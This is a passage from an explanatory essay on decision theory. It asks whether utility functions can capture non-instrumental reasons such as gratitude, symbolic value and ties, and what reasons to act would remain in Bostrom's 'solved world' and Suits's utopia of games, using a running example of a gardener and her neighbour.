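
*Rationally choosing to follow norms* defends a similar treatment of social norms. Critics of rational choice theory argue that it can explain only behaviour aimed at outcomes, so it cannot explain someone who queues simply because it is the proper thing to do. The essay replies that "outcome" can mean either what an act causes or what the agent aims at. Someone who queues for its own sake may not be aiming at anything the queueing causes, but she does aim to queue. The theory allows her to prefer one act to another for itself.

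### Whether a consequence can mention the act

In Savage's theory, an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, so two acts with the same consequence in every state are the same act. If the gardener's consequences include only facts about trees, thanking her neighbour and saying nothing are therefore the same act. Including the thanks in the consequences separates them but causes other problems.

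Savage derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences among all such assignments. Any consequence must therefore be possible in any state, whatever the consequences in the other states. This is easy to imagine if the consequences are numbers of trees. But suppose the gardener must decide whether to allow a bonfire before she knows which way the wind will blow, and the consequences include "ten trees after refusing the bonfire" and "nine trees after allowing it". The theory then includes an act that has the first consequence if the wind blows north and the second if it blows south. Nobody could perform this act, because the gardener's decision can't depend on which way the wind later blows.

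The problem arises when we try to measure her utilities, because the proof relies on preferences among acts of this kind and she may not have any. We could ask how she would rank such acts if they were possible. That works for many fanciful gambles, which people can judge without expecting anyone to offer them, but it works less well when an act contradicts the description of its own consequences, as this one does.

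The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem by assigning utilities to propositions. "She thanks him" is a proposition, just as "ten trees survive" is, so an act can have a utility of its own, which Jeffrey called its desirability. This is the average utility of the ways in which the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if it is true. If the gardener is certain to have nine or ten trees,

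U(thanks) = P(10 trees | thanks) × U(10 trees and thanks) + P(9 trees | thanks) × U(9 trees and thanks)

where the bar means "given". The formula combines the thanks only with circumstances in which she gives them, so it requires no impossible acts. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the expected utility of an act calculated in this way is simply equal to the act's utility. Evidential decision theory tells people to choose the act with the highest such value.

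Jeffrey's calculation can also rate an act higher because it is evidence of a good outcome, even if the act does nothing to cause that outcome. Suppose the gardener again values only the number of surviving trees. When she is distracted, she forgets both to thank people and to shut the gate that keeps the goat out. There is a 99% chance that all ten trees will survive if she thanks her neighbour, and a 90% chance if she doesn't. The only other possibility is that nine survive. Thanking him then has a desirability of 0.999 and silence has 0.99, although she gives no weight to thanks and thanking him doesn't affect whether the gate is shut. A higher desirability therefore doesn't prove that she values the act.

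Causal decision theorists count only the difference an act would make, so they would call the two options equal. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes that, on this view, rational people sometimes choose an act when they could have chosen a more desirable one. But a causal theorist can still write gratitude into the utility function. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities of an option's outcomes must depend causally on the option. An outcome can be "ten trees and thanks", so the thanks count but the news about the gate does not. If the gardener is certain of her trees whatever she does, her thanks are not evidence about them, and the two theories agree.

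Jeffrey's theory has another drawback for agents with bounded utility. If an agent's utilities have no upper or lower limit, her preferences among propositions determine both her probabilities and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, her utilities. If her utilities are bounded, different combinations of probabilities and utilities can fit the same preferences. Here are two descriptions of someone thinking about next spring.

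| Next spring | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Good | probability 1/4, utility 1 | probability 3/8, utility 2/3 |
| Middling | probability 1/2, utility 0 | probability 1/2, utility 0 |
| Bad | probability 1/4, utility −1 | probability 1/8, utility −2 |

In both descriptions, "good or bad" has a desirability of 0, the same as "middling". "Good or middling" has 1/3 in the first and 2/7 in the second, which puts it between "good" and "middling". The other combinations also have the same order in both. We therefore cannot tell from her preferences whether a bad spring is as far below a middling one as a good spring is above it, or three times as far but less likely. The same uncertainty would affect the weight of the gardener's thanks. It disappears if we have independent evidence of her probabilities, such as her judgements about which of two events is likelier.

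### When the process changes the ranking

Economists often use the weak axiom of revealed preference to test whether choices are consistent. If someone picks A when she could have had B, the axiom says she should not pick B on another occasion when she could have A, unless she is indifferent between them. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a person who seems to break this rule out of politeness. She takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but takes nothing when there is only one, though she could have taken an apple or nothing both times. Her choices make sense once we know that she doesn't want to take the last apple. Sen concludes that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

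Sandbu's *Valuing Processes* shows that people who care about processes can still satisfy the weak axiom, provided that their preferences meet certain conditions of separability. A simple case shows why a condition of this kind helps. Suppose the gardener wants to give her neighbour a jar of jam and likes to choose presents herself. Choosing the jar herself adds a fixed amount of value, whichever jar it is, so the value of each possible present is

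f(jar) + g(process)

She compares jars that she would choose by the same process, so g is the same for all of them and cannot change which is best. She therefore picks the jar with the highest f from any shelf, so her choices among jars satisfy the axiom.

The person with the apples does not meet this condition, because the value of taking an apple depends on how many are in the bowl. We could remove the inconsistency by counting "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different outcomes. But then the option she refused the first time was not available the second time, so the axiom no longer applies to the pair of choices. If we can always divide an outcome in two to avoid an inconsistency, no choices will ever be inconsistent.

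### Functions that fit any behaviour

The same freedom lets us fit a utility function to any behaviour, even a thermostat's. Whatever the gardener does, we could assign 1 to the outcome in which she does it and 0 to every other outcome. She would then be maximising her utility whether she thanked her neighbour, insulted him or counted the fence posts.

We must know what she will do before we can write such a function, so it predicts nothing and does not help explain her choice. Comparing two agents' functions would show only that the agents did different things, so we cannot defend these functions by saying that they put very different agents into a common form for comparison.

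The rescored function v avoids this if we fix the descriptions and weights before looking at her choices. It implies that she will accept a 40% risk to one tree to thank her neighbour, but not a 60% risk. If she refuses even a 10% risk, the weight of 0.05 is wrong. If we respond to every such failure with a new description of the outcome, we are again fitting the function to whatever she does.

Broome proposes that we may describe two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem circular. Maurice explains that mountaineering frightens him and sightseeing bores him, but that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. If avoiding cowardice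 is a good reason for a preference, staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and his preferences aren't circular. If it isn't a good reason, the two outcomes are the same and his preferences are irrational.

Under this rule, we may include thanks in the gardener's outcomes if it is rational to care whether she has thanked someone who helped her. We could not do the same for a gardener who wanted to thank people only on odd-numbered days, unless the date mattered for some further reason. We can therefore answer the charge that the theory is empty, but we cannot use the utility function to find out whether gratitude is a reason, because we have to decide that before we know which outcomes to list.

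Broome uses this point against followers of David Hume who believe that people can be irrational for being inconsistent but never for what they care about. If they accept his limit, they must admit that some preferences are irrational in themselves. If they reject it, Maurice can always escape the charge of inconsistency by saying that he cares about the difference. A Humean might reply that it is enough to find out which differences Maurice really cares about, and that we can look for evidence in his other choices. This reply preserves the theory as an explanation of behaviour, since Maurice may be lying about his fear of cowardice. But it does not help with the gardener who sincerely cares about odd-numbered days, because the Humean must still accept the gardener as rational.

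### A separate score for what an act stands for

Nozick's approach makes it possible to leave the outcomes alone. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he proposed that the value of choosing an act A, which he called its decision-value, is a weighted sum:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

CEU and EEU are the act's expected utilities according to causal and evidential decision theory, respectively. SU is its symbolic utility, which comes from what the act stands for. The three Ws are weights that reflect how much confidence or importance the agent gives each consideration.

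Suppose the gardener is certain of her ten trees and counts only trees in her outcomes. CEU and EEU are then 1 whether she thanks her neighbour or not. If thanking him has a symbolic utility of 1 and silence has 0, and the symbolic weight is 0.05 out of a total of 1, thanking him has a decision-value of 1 and silence has 0.95. Her expected utility is at its maximum either way, but the calculation still includes a reason to thank him because she no longer chooses by expected utility alone. The argument at the start of the section also applies to decision-value, however. If all her options had the highest possible decision-value, it would not favour any of them.

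The numbers are the same as those of the rescored function, and in simple cases the two methods lead to the same choices. They can differ when what an act expresses depends on the risk involved. The gardener's all-night vigil, for instance, expresses devotion only if the danger to the trees is serious. If she used comprehensive outcomes, she would have to include the size of the danger in every description of the result, which would add to the impossible acts that Savage's theory requires her to rank. Nozick's formula lets her leave the outcomes as they are and give the vigil a different symbolic utility in each situation.

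Nozick explains in his lectures how one act can stand for many. A person who adopts the principle "never eat snacks between meals" ties this snack to all her future snacks, as if eating this one meant she would eat them all. She now weighs the small pleasure of one snack against the bad effects of a lifetime of snacking, which may help her resist it. A gardener with the principle "always thank people who help" could likewise treat one failure to thank someone as standing for all such failures.

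Some of this is ordinary cause and effect. Nozick thinks that breaking a principle makes further breaches more likely, partly because the person becomes discouraged. That effect gives the gardener an instrumental reason, which would disappear if she were going to die tonight. The symbolic part is harder to fit into a utility function over outcomes. Suppose she expects ten people to help her, and each failure to thank someone makes the outcome worse by 0.01, so all ten make it worse by 0.1. Under the principle, the first failure counts against her as though it were all ten, so it has a disutility of 0.1. Nozick insists that the next failure also has a disutility of 0.1, even though she has already broken the principle. Adding up the disutilities of all ten failures would give 1, which is ten times the actual loss. The symbolic disutility therefore belongs to each choice as she makes it, and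 we cannot treat it as a quantity that accumulates in the outcome.

*Nozick, Ramsey, and symbolic utility (2008)* compares this with an idea Frank Ramsey used in 1926 to measure utility. Ramsey needed gambles that depended on something the agent didn't care about, such as the fall of a coin. He called a proposition ethically neutral if its truth or falsity makes no difference to the value of a world that is otherwise the same. A bet on whether the gardener will thank her neighbour would be useless for measuring how much she wants a tree, because she may care about the thanks as well as the prize. The article argues that symbolic utility resembles Ramsey's non-neutral propositions, and that it is part of what expected utility is constructed from and cannot be reduced to expected utility. If so, it would be a mistake to treat symbolic utility as just another prize.

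However, the formula alone doesn't answer the charge of emptiness. Almost any act can stand for something, and a large enough symbolic term could justify counting the fence posts. Anyone who uses the formula therefore needs a limit like Broome's on which symbolic meanings make it rational to prefer an act.

### Reasons without an exchange rate

Both methods give the gardener's thanks a price in trees. If their weight in the rescored function is w, each tree has a weight of (1 − w)/10, and she should thank her neighbour whenever the risk to one tree is below

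10w/(1 − w)

A small weight lowers this figure, but never to zero. If w is 0.001, she should still accept a risk of up to about 1%. Some reasons do not seem to work like this. A person may think that she should leave a neighbour's diary closed however many trees she could save by reading it, or that gratitude should decide between options only when no tree is at stake.

If the value of trees is capped, a finite weight on leaving the diary closed can exceed the value of any number of trees. Suppose the gardener's utility function gives a weight of 0.99 to leaving the diary closed and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among her ten trees. She should not read the diary even if that would save all ten for certain, because together they are worth only 0.01. If the value of trees had no limit, then for any finite weight on leaving the diary closed, some number of trees would be worth more.

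This weight still allows a trade when she is uncertain. Suppose an old notebook in the shed is almost certainly her own record of tree diseases, and opening it would save one tree. She should open it if the chance that it is her neighbour's diary is below about 1 in 990. Someone who thinks privacy can never be traded could put it on a separate scale that always takes priority over trees. But this gives up the axiom of continuity, and the gardener would then have to let all ten trees die if there were even a one in a billion chance that the notebook was the diary. Most people would find that absurd. She could also remove reading the diary from her options and maximise utility over the rest, but she would then need a rule for how likely it must be that the notebook is the diary before opening it counts as reading the diary.

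No positive weight on gratitude is small enough if gratitude never justifies risking a tree. She prefers ten trees with thanks to ten trees without, and prefers either to nine trees with thanks. Continuity requires a probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which she is indifferent between ten trees without thanks and a gamble that has probability p of ten trees with thanks and probability 1 − p of nine trees with thanks. No such p exists, because she rejects any gamble that risks a tree. A lexical second tier, which is a further score that she consults only when her options tie on trees, would represent her preferences exactly.

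## What can guide choice when the best options tie

If we leave the gardener's utility function as it is, thanking her neighbour and saying nothing are tied, so expected-utility theory permits both. She will still do one or the other, and she may choose on some basis that her utility function leaves out.

### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished two ways of taking one option over another. As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person chooses when differences in her preferences determine what she takes, and picks when she is indifferent. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who may take only one sweet from a bowl of sweets that all look the same. The guest would rather have a sweet than not, but has no reason to take one rather than another. Leibniz held that "in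 things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", because a choice needs a reason, but the guest can still pick a sweet without such a reason.

Picking is common, according to Pettigrew's review of her collected essays, *Normal Rationality*. The options can differ, as long as the person doesn't care about the differences or doesn't know about them. People often adopt a rule for such cases, such as always taking the left-hand can of soup from the shelf. The shopper adopts this rule because she is indifferent between the cans, though someone watching might conclude that she prefers left-hand ones. In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, Stone (2014) treats picking as one of four ways to decide when reasons don't single out an option, along with randomising, deferring and judging. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone also distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch or a brute desire,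 and concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification.

Something can settle a tie without being a reason that the theory missed, as the shopper's rule does. She has a reason to have some rule, because it saves her from dithering, but that reason would equally support a rule of taking the right-hand can. Her rule applies only to ties, since she would take the right-hand can if it were a penny cheaper.

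The presumption of innocence breaks ties in the evidence rather than in expected utility. When the evidence for and against a defendant is evenly balanced, the court acquits. Pettigrew points out that this rule has a substantive basis, since people would rather acquit the guilty than convict the innocent. That preference gives acquittal the higher expected utility. Suppose a wrongful conviction scores −10, a wrongful acquittal −1 and a correct verdict 0. If guilt and innocence are equally likely, convicting has an expected utility of −5 and acquitting −0.5.

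The neighbour's help is a reason to thank him and not a reason to keep quiet, so it differs from the shopper's reason for her rule. If the gardener thanks him for that reason, then on the representational view we used the wrong utility function, and the theory itself left nothing out. If utility measures goodness instead, the theory may leave out this reason.

Ullmann-Margalit describes picking as involving both symmetrical preferences and equally balanced reasons. A gardener who cares nothing for gratitude has no preference between thanking the man who helped her and staying silent, but her reasons are not balanced if his help is a reason to thank him whatever she wants. In that case, she can pick silence without inconsistency and still be making a mistake. Picking is quick and suits the bowl of sweets, but it gives no weight to a reason like gratitude.

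### A second score for breaking ties

If the gardener cares about gratitude but would never risk a tree for it, a lexical second tier fits her preferences. Each option gets a pair of scores, the first for expected utility from trees and the second for thanks. Thanking him scores (1, 1) and silence scores (1, 0), so she thanks him.

These preferences violate continuity, but they can satisfy the other standard axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Hausner published in 1954. The theorem applies to preferences that are complete, transitive and independent. Independence is separability for gambles, meaning that what two gambles have in common must not affect the choice between them. A list of scores can always represent such preferences. Each score is averaged in the usual way, and later scores matter only when all earlier ones tie.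 If the preferences also satisfy continuity, a single score is enough.

There is no rate at which the thanks score trades off against the tree score. The thanks score matters only between options with equal tree scores, so we could add any multiple of the tree score to it without changing any choice.

The cost of this device appears as soon as the trees are at any risk. If thanking the neighbour carries a one-in-a-billion risk to one tree, the pairs become

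(1 − 10^(−10), 1) for thanks and (1, 0) for silence

and she must say nothing. Raising the thanks score to a million would not help. A real gardener is never quite certain of her trees, and walking to the neighbour's gate will alter their prospects by some minute amount. The first score would then settle nearly every decision. It might sometimes favour thanking him, but only because of a negligible benefit to a tree.

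Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexical objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice. One of their examples is an agent that first tries to reach a goal and then to take as little time as possible. A second tier works well for reasons of economy like this one, which should never compromise the goal. It works less well for gratitude, since most people would accept a one-in-a-billion risk to a tree to thank someone.

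Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, defends the opposite view, that a minor consideration need not break a tie. In his example, two lotteries offer the same chance of a holiday in Hawaii, but the second also gives losers a free magazine. Independence requires anyone who likes the magazine to prefer the second lottery. Lehmann thinks a rational person could be indifferent, because she is thinking about the holiday. He adds a lottery for a trip to Paris, which she has judged, after long deliberation, to be exactly as good as Hawaii, and it would be odd if a free magazine could change that judgement.

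In his model, some outcomes can be infinitely more valuable than others, and a difference counts only if it is more than infinitesimal relative to the larger value. If the gardener valued her trees infinitely more than gratitude, thanking and staying silent would tie as long as she had her ten trees. Gratitude would affect her choice only if she had no trees and no prospect of any. The model gives up independence as well as continuity, and it suits someone who thinks thanks are trivial compared with the trees.

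### Treating small differences as ties

The gardener could stop tiny risks from overriding gratitude by treating two options as tied on trees whenever their first scores differ by less than some threshold d. If d is 0.01, the expected loss from a 10% risk to one tree, she can thank her neighbour despite a one-in-a-billion risk. But suppose she has three options, and thanking him properly takes her away from the goat for longer than shouting from the gate.

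| Option | Risk to one tree | Tree score | Thanks score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Shout thanks from the gate | 6% | 0.994 | 1 |
| Visit him | 12% | 0.988 | 2 |

Shouting beats silence, because their tree scores differ by only 0.006 and shouting has the higher thanks score. Visiting beats shouting for the same reason. But silence beats visiting, because their tree scores differ by 0.012, which is over the threshold. So whichever option she picks, she prefers another. The same cycle arises for any positive threshold d if the tree scores are 1, 1 − 0.6d and 1 − 1.2d.

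She can avoid the cycle by comparing every option with the best available tree score. The visit falls 0.012 short of that score, so she rules it out and shouts from the gate. If she could not stay silent, the best available score would be 0.994, the visit would fall only 0.006 short, and she would visit him. Whether she visits or shouts therefore depends on whether she could stay silent, even though she would not choose silence.

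Rounding the tree scores to the nearest hundredth also prevents a cycle. Silence then scores 1.00 and both forms of thanks score 0.99, so she says nothing. But rounding makes some tiny differences decisive. A tree score of 0.9951 would beat 0.9949 whatever the thanks scores were, while 0.9851 and 0.9949 would be treated as equal even though they are much further apart.

Small losses also add up. If ten neighbours have helped her, and thanking each one carries a 6% risk of losing a different tree, every decision passes the test on its own. Together they lower her expected utility by 0.06, six times the threshold, and give her about a 46% chance of losing at least one tree if the risks are independent.

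A threshold makes the most sense when the gardener's estimates are rough and a difference of less than d may be an error. If she thinks gratitude is worth a small risk, she can give gratitude a fixed weight in her utility function and make the same trade without a cycle.

### Ruling out options first

A constraint first rules out some options, and the gardener then ranks the rest by expected utility alone, so no cycle can arise among them. If she must not leave a helper unthanked, she can't stay silent, even to spare a tree a minute risk. But she would also have to thank her neighbour if it meant losing all ten trees. That priority is too strong for gratitude, though some people would accept it for a duty not to read a neighbour's diary.

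A constraint also has to cover acts that may or may not breach it. Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways of limiting a risk R while keeping a cost C low:

- *Constraint*: minimise C among the options for which R ≤ δ.
- *Penalty*: minimise C + λR.
- *Lexical order*: minimise R, and use C only to break ties.

They illustrate these methods with someone who wants a short path to a target, where R is the share of the path that lies in a dangerous area. The lexical method gives the shortest path that avoids the area, while the penalty method gives a shorter path that cuts through it. A constraint can give either path, depending on the limit δ. If δ is zero, the constraint gives the safe path here, but it would permit no path if every route crossed the dangerous area. The lexical method would still select the least dangerous route in that case.

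Suppose the gardener sets a limit of 1% on the chance of reading her neighbour's diary. Opening a notebook in the shed would save a tree, but there is a 2% chance that the notebook is the diary, so the limit rules out opening it. She could instead toss a fair coin and open the notebook only if it lands heads. The overall chance of reading the diary is then 1%, which the limit allows, and she has an even chance of saving the tree. But if the coin lands heads, following the plan means taking the same 2% risk that the limit ruled out before the toss. This violates independence. Shakerinava and colleagues note that constrained problems can require an agent to randomise in this way, while lexical orders never do under their assumptions.

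She could prevent this by applying the limit to each act after the coin has landed. But she could then open a hundred notebooks, each with an independent 0.9% chance of being somebody's diary, and have about a 60% chance of reading at least one diary. Anyone who adopts a constraint must therefore decide whether it applies to single acts or to whole plans, and both choices have problems.

Constraints are suited to reasons that require something of people and that people are unwilling to trade, such as privacy and some promises, but not to reasons that only permit an action, such as the fan's reason to cheer at yesterday's match.

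### Indifferent or undecided

Equal scores represent indifference, but the gardener might lack a preference without thinking her options equally good. She may see a point in thanking her neighbour and a point in leaving a busy man in peace, and be unable to say how the two compare. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses hard cases of this sort, in which each option has reasons in its favour but comparing those reasons doesn't settle which to choose. The gardener's preferences are then incomplete, and a single utility function cannot represent them, because it would have to score one option higher or both the same.

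The usual way to tell the difference is to improve one option slightly. If a person is indifferent between two jobs, an extra pound a year for one of them should make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she was not indifferent. When both options already have the highest possible utility, neither can improve, so we have to make one of them worse instead.

Suppose thanking the neighbour now carries a 1% risk to one tree. If the gardener was indifferent between thanks and silence, she must now prefer silence, since anything worse than one of two equally good options is also worse than the other. If she still has no preference between them, even though she prefers thanking him without the risk to thanking him with it, her preferences are incomplete. If she now prefers silence, she may have been indifferent before, or the risk may have been large enough to decide a comparison that was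 previously open. To find out which, she can consider smaller risks, attached to either thanks or silence. If she was indifferent, even the smallest risk to one option will make her prefer the other.

The test also distinguishes indifference from the other attitudes to gratitude.

| Gardener's attitude | Both options safe | 1% risk to a tree if she thanks him |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to gratitude | No preference | Silence |
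| Incomplete preferences | No preference | No preference |
| Gratitude as a second tier | Thanks | Silence |
| Gratitude with a weight of 0.05 | Thanks | Thanks |

One observed choice would reveal little, because a gardener with no preference may pick either option. The test shows whether the tie is a settled judgement or whether further thought about the reasons might still help, but not which option to take. If the judgement is settled, she can toss a coin without losing anything she cares about.

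### Several utility functions at once

We can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, studies the rule that an agent likes gamble p at least as much as gamble q exactly when every function in the set U agrees:

p ≿ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

One can think of the set of utility functions as a committee that must be unanimous, or as the different tastes a person thinks she may have in future. If the functions disagree about two gambles, she has no preference between them. Leonetti proves that if the possible outcomes are countable, such a set can represent preferences exactly when they are transitive, rank every gamble as at least as good as itself, and satisfy independence and a form of continuity. A different continuity condition guarantees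 that every function in the set can be bounded.

Suppose the gardener's set contains two functions, the original one, which counts only trees, and the rescored one, which gives thanks a weight of 0.05. If the trees are safe, thanking him and staying silent tie on the first function, and thanking him scores higher on the second. Silence scores higher on neither function, so she prefers to thank him. If thanking him puts one tree at a 1% risk, silence scores higher on the first function and thanking him scores higher on the second, so she has no preference. Silence scores higher on both only if the risk is above 10/19, the limit already set by the rescored function.

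Equivalently, the weight of her thanks lies somewhere between 0 and 0.05. Gratitude can then break an exact tie and still matter when there is a small risk, without having an exact value in trees. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly lists utilities that are intervals or vectors as ways to model people with incomplete preferences.

Suppose the function that counts only trees is replaced by one that also gives a weight of 0.05 to leaving the neighbour in peace. With the trees safe, thanking the neighbour scores 0.95 on this new function and 1 on the other, and staying silent has the reverse scores. She has no better option than these two, but neither reaches the maximum on both functions. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore have no better option available and still be below the maximum on one of her functions.

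Such a set can also represent a permitting reason. For the fan at yesterday's match, one function might rank cheering above sitting quietly and another might do the reverse, while both rank counting the fence posts last. Neither cheering nor sitting quietly would then be a mistake, and both would still rank above an act with no point. But this also implies that counting the posts would be a mistake, which seems harsh.

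The main drawback is that the set gives no guidance when its functions rank the options differently, and careless picking can then leave an agent worse off. The gardener who values both thanks and leaving her neighbour in peace might plan to thank him safely, switch to silence, and then switch to thanking him with a 1% risk to a tree, because at each switch she has no preference between the two options. Her final plan is worse than her first on both functions. To avoid this, she has to remember which options she has given up and refuse anything worse than one of them.

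## A solved world: reasons to act when nothing needs doing

Suppose machines now look after the gardener's ten trees and could grow her a hundred more by morning if she asked. They can also do everything else anyone needs done. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls this a solved world. The people in it live in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. He asks what point their lives would have.

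Whether the gardener is now at her ceiling, where no effort of hers could improve any result, depends on what counts as a result.

### What machines could take over

Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with it by developing a culture of leisure, with more time for hobbies, art, sport and conversation. Deep redundancy extends to leisure too. A gardener might take up running to keep fit, but tiny robots could condition her body while she slept. She might study botany, but a machine could put the knowledge straight into her brain.

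In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom says he thinks people in a solved world could still feel pleasure, contemplate beauty and truth, and give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer's goal includes a restriction on the means, because she wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, and placing it there by hand would not count.

Some people will want a purpose they didn't invent themselves, and Bostrom thinks other people could supply one. Suppose the neighbour would love a pear the gardener had grown herself, and she wants him to have it. A machine could produce an identical pear, but not one she had grown. Her work is a constitutive contribution because it is part of what he wants. *Book Review*, on the website Astral Codex Ten, finds such purposes gimmicky when people create them deliberately, as when one person vows to be sad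 unless another climbs Everest. Bostrom admits that his own two-person example is "a bit hokey", but he thinks traditions work in a subtler way. If robots performed a village's harvest festival, the villagers would not have kept up their tradition.

He calls these reasons quiet values and compares them to stars, which are too faint to see until the sun goes down. But some non-instrumental reasons would not survive. Keeping a night's vigil over trees has no point if machines already keep them safe, because a vigil needs something left to achieve.

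Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not say how to weigh what remains against what people would lose. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must produce value in the world, which nobody could do if human effort were entirely redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough for a meaningful life, and that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton finds the appreciation-based theory of meaning plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals.

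Hammerton also suspects that many readers will not see why deep redundancy deserves so much attention. Bostrom answers that extreme conditions can separate the elements of our values, much as a particle accelerator separates the constituents of matter. This is a good reason to consider a solved world even if nobody ever lives in one.

### Games as what remains

The philosopher Bernard Suits had considered a similar world in *The Grasshopper*, first published in 1978. He defined playing a game, in brief, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Ridge (2021), in *Games and the Good Life*, sets out the three elements of the full definition:

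- *A goal* that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole.
- *Rules* that forbid some of the more efficient ways of reaching it, such as dropping the ball in by hand.
- *An attitude* of accepting the rules because they make the activity possible.

Suits's argument about utopia starts from prudence, which he defines as a willingness to give up something good, such as leisure, only when this is necessary for something better, such as survival. A prudent person also tries to reduce the number of such sacrifices, ideally to zero. If she succeeded completely, she would no longer need prudence. Suits then imagines a world with no scarcity of goods or knowledge. Farming and science would be pointless because people would already have all the food and knowledge they wanted. Games would still have a point, since players choose their own obstacles and do not depend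 on scarcity to provide them. He concludes that games would be the only intrinsically valuable activity left. He thinks people could also bring back many kinds of work as games. A gardener, for example, could raise a tree with a spade and a watering can.

The conclusion is too strong if the gardener also has a reason to thank her neighbour or not to read his diary. Ridge defends the weaker claim that games are an especially resilient source of value. A machine can put a ball in a hole, but the gardener has to play a round of golf herself to have played one. The rules of a game limit the means a player may use, and this creates a result that someone still has to achieve.

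In *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, Yorke (2019) challenges Suits's further claim that a life of playing games is the "ideal of existence". He argues that a post-instrumental culture would be so different from ours that we cannot imagine which games people would play, and that we therefore have no good reason to think their lives would be ideal. His argument does not affect Ridge's weaker claim, because we already know of games that people enjoy without needing anything from them.

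*Book Review* suggests that even familiar sports might not survive. If scientists could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she could lift, a contest would have little excitement. That would spoil it for anyone watching or competing to find out who would win. It would matter less to someone who enjoyed the lifting, just as climbers still climb mountains when they know the route and can expect to reach the top.

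### Whether trivial goals are worth pursuing

Some critics think striving for a trivial goal is pointless, however hard the goal is to reach. Ridge describes the philosopher John Tasioulas's example of Joe, who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass on as many lawns as he can. Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day, and becomes ten times as good at it as an amateur. He finds this fulfilling but gets little pleasure from it.

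Thomas Hurka holds that achieving a difficult goal is valuable for its own sake even if the goal is worthless, which implies that Joe's grass-counting has value. Tasioulas thinks it obviously has none. On his view, overcoming a difficulty is valuable only if the activity is worthwhile in some other way, and games are usually worthwhile as play. If Joe counted grass with other people for fun, for no more than a week a year, it would be more plausible to call his skill an achievement. Ridge agrees with Tasioulas. He points out that the man with the world's longest fingernails showed perseverance, which is a virtue, but this doesn't mean growing them was worth doing.

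If Tasioulas and Ridge are right, the difficulty of golf does not by itself give people in a solved world a reason to play, but its value as play may. Suits could not easily appeal to the value of play here, because he defined play as diverting resources from instrumental uses. On that definition, people with no instrumental needs would have nothing to divert, so they could not play. Ridge finds this consequence highly counterintuitive and uses a different definition.

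According to Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), Suits also thought people in his utopia might come to see their games as trivial and feel that nothing they had ever done was worthwhile. They would then either vanish (oblivion) or convince themselves that the world still needs their work (delusion). Deborah Vossen, whose research the article describes, hopes to avoid both outcomes by making "being-in-the-zone" the goal of life. This is a mindful state in which people contemplate goods such as truth, beauty and love, and the best games would help everyone reach it. But machines in a solved world could presumably produce this state of mind directly. Games would then be an inefficient means to it, unless reaching it through play is part of what makes it valuable.

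Ordinary games suggest that people can pursue a goal wholeheartedly without believing that reaching it matters, contrary to the assumption behind the choice between oblivion and delusion.

### Playing to win for the sake of the struggle

In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen (2019) distinguishes two reasons for trying to win. In achievement play, a player wants to win for its own sake or for what winning brings, such as money. In striving play, she takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, which reverses the usual relation between means and ends.

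Nguyen used to play racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, and he had no lasting interest in beating her. He imagines that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept, but Nguyen could sensibly refuse, since the lessons would spoil an even match. He also describes "stupid games", which are fun only if people try to win, although the best part is failing. In Twister, players try to keep their balance in awkward positions, and the funniest moment is when they all fall over.

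Striving play can still be instrumental, as when someone runs marathons for her health. In a solved world she could be healthy without running, so she would lose this reason, but she might still run for the experience. She would not have to deceive herself that the finish line mattered, because she could admit before and after the race that it didn't.

However, Nguyen thinks that during the game the player must treat winning as something very like a final end. If she kept her real purpose in mind, she would have a reason to delay winning to prolong the struggle. A friend of Nguyen's was losing at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son. Whenever the father was about to lose, the boy gave him money so that he could bankrupt his father again. Nguyen argues that adults who reasoned this way could not become fully absorbed in a game, and would lose much of what they played for.

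### The ball in the hole and the round of golf

A utility function can score the state of the world at the end, or it can score the whole history that led there. Suppose the gardener takes up golf and can either hit the ball with a club or carry it to the hole. She has a 95% chance of finishing before dark if she uses the club, and is certain to finish if she carries the ball. These are the expected utilities under two functions:

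| Function | By club | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Final state: 1 if the ball is in the hole | 0.95 | 1 |
| History: 1 if she gets it there with a club | 0.95 | 0 |

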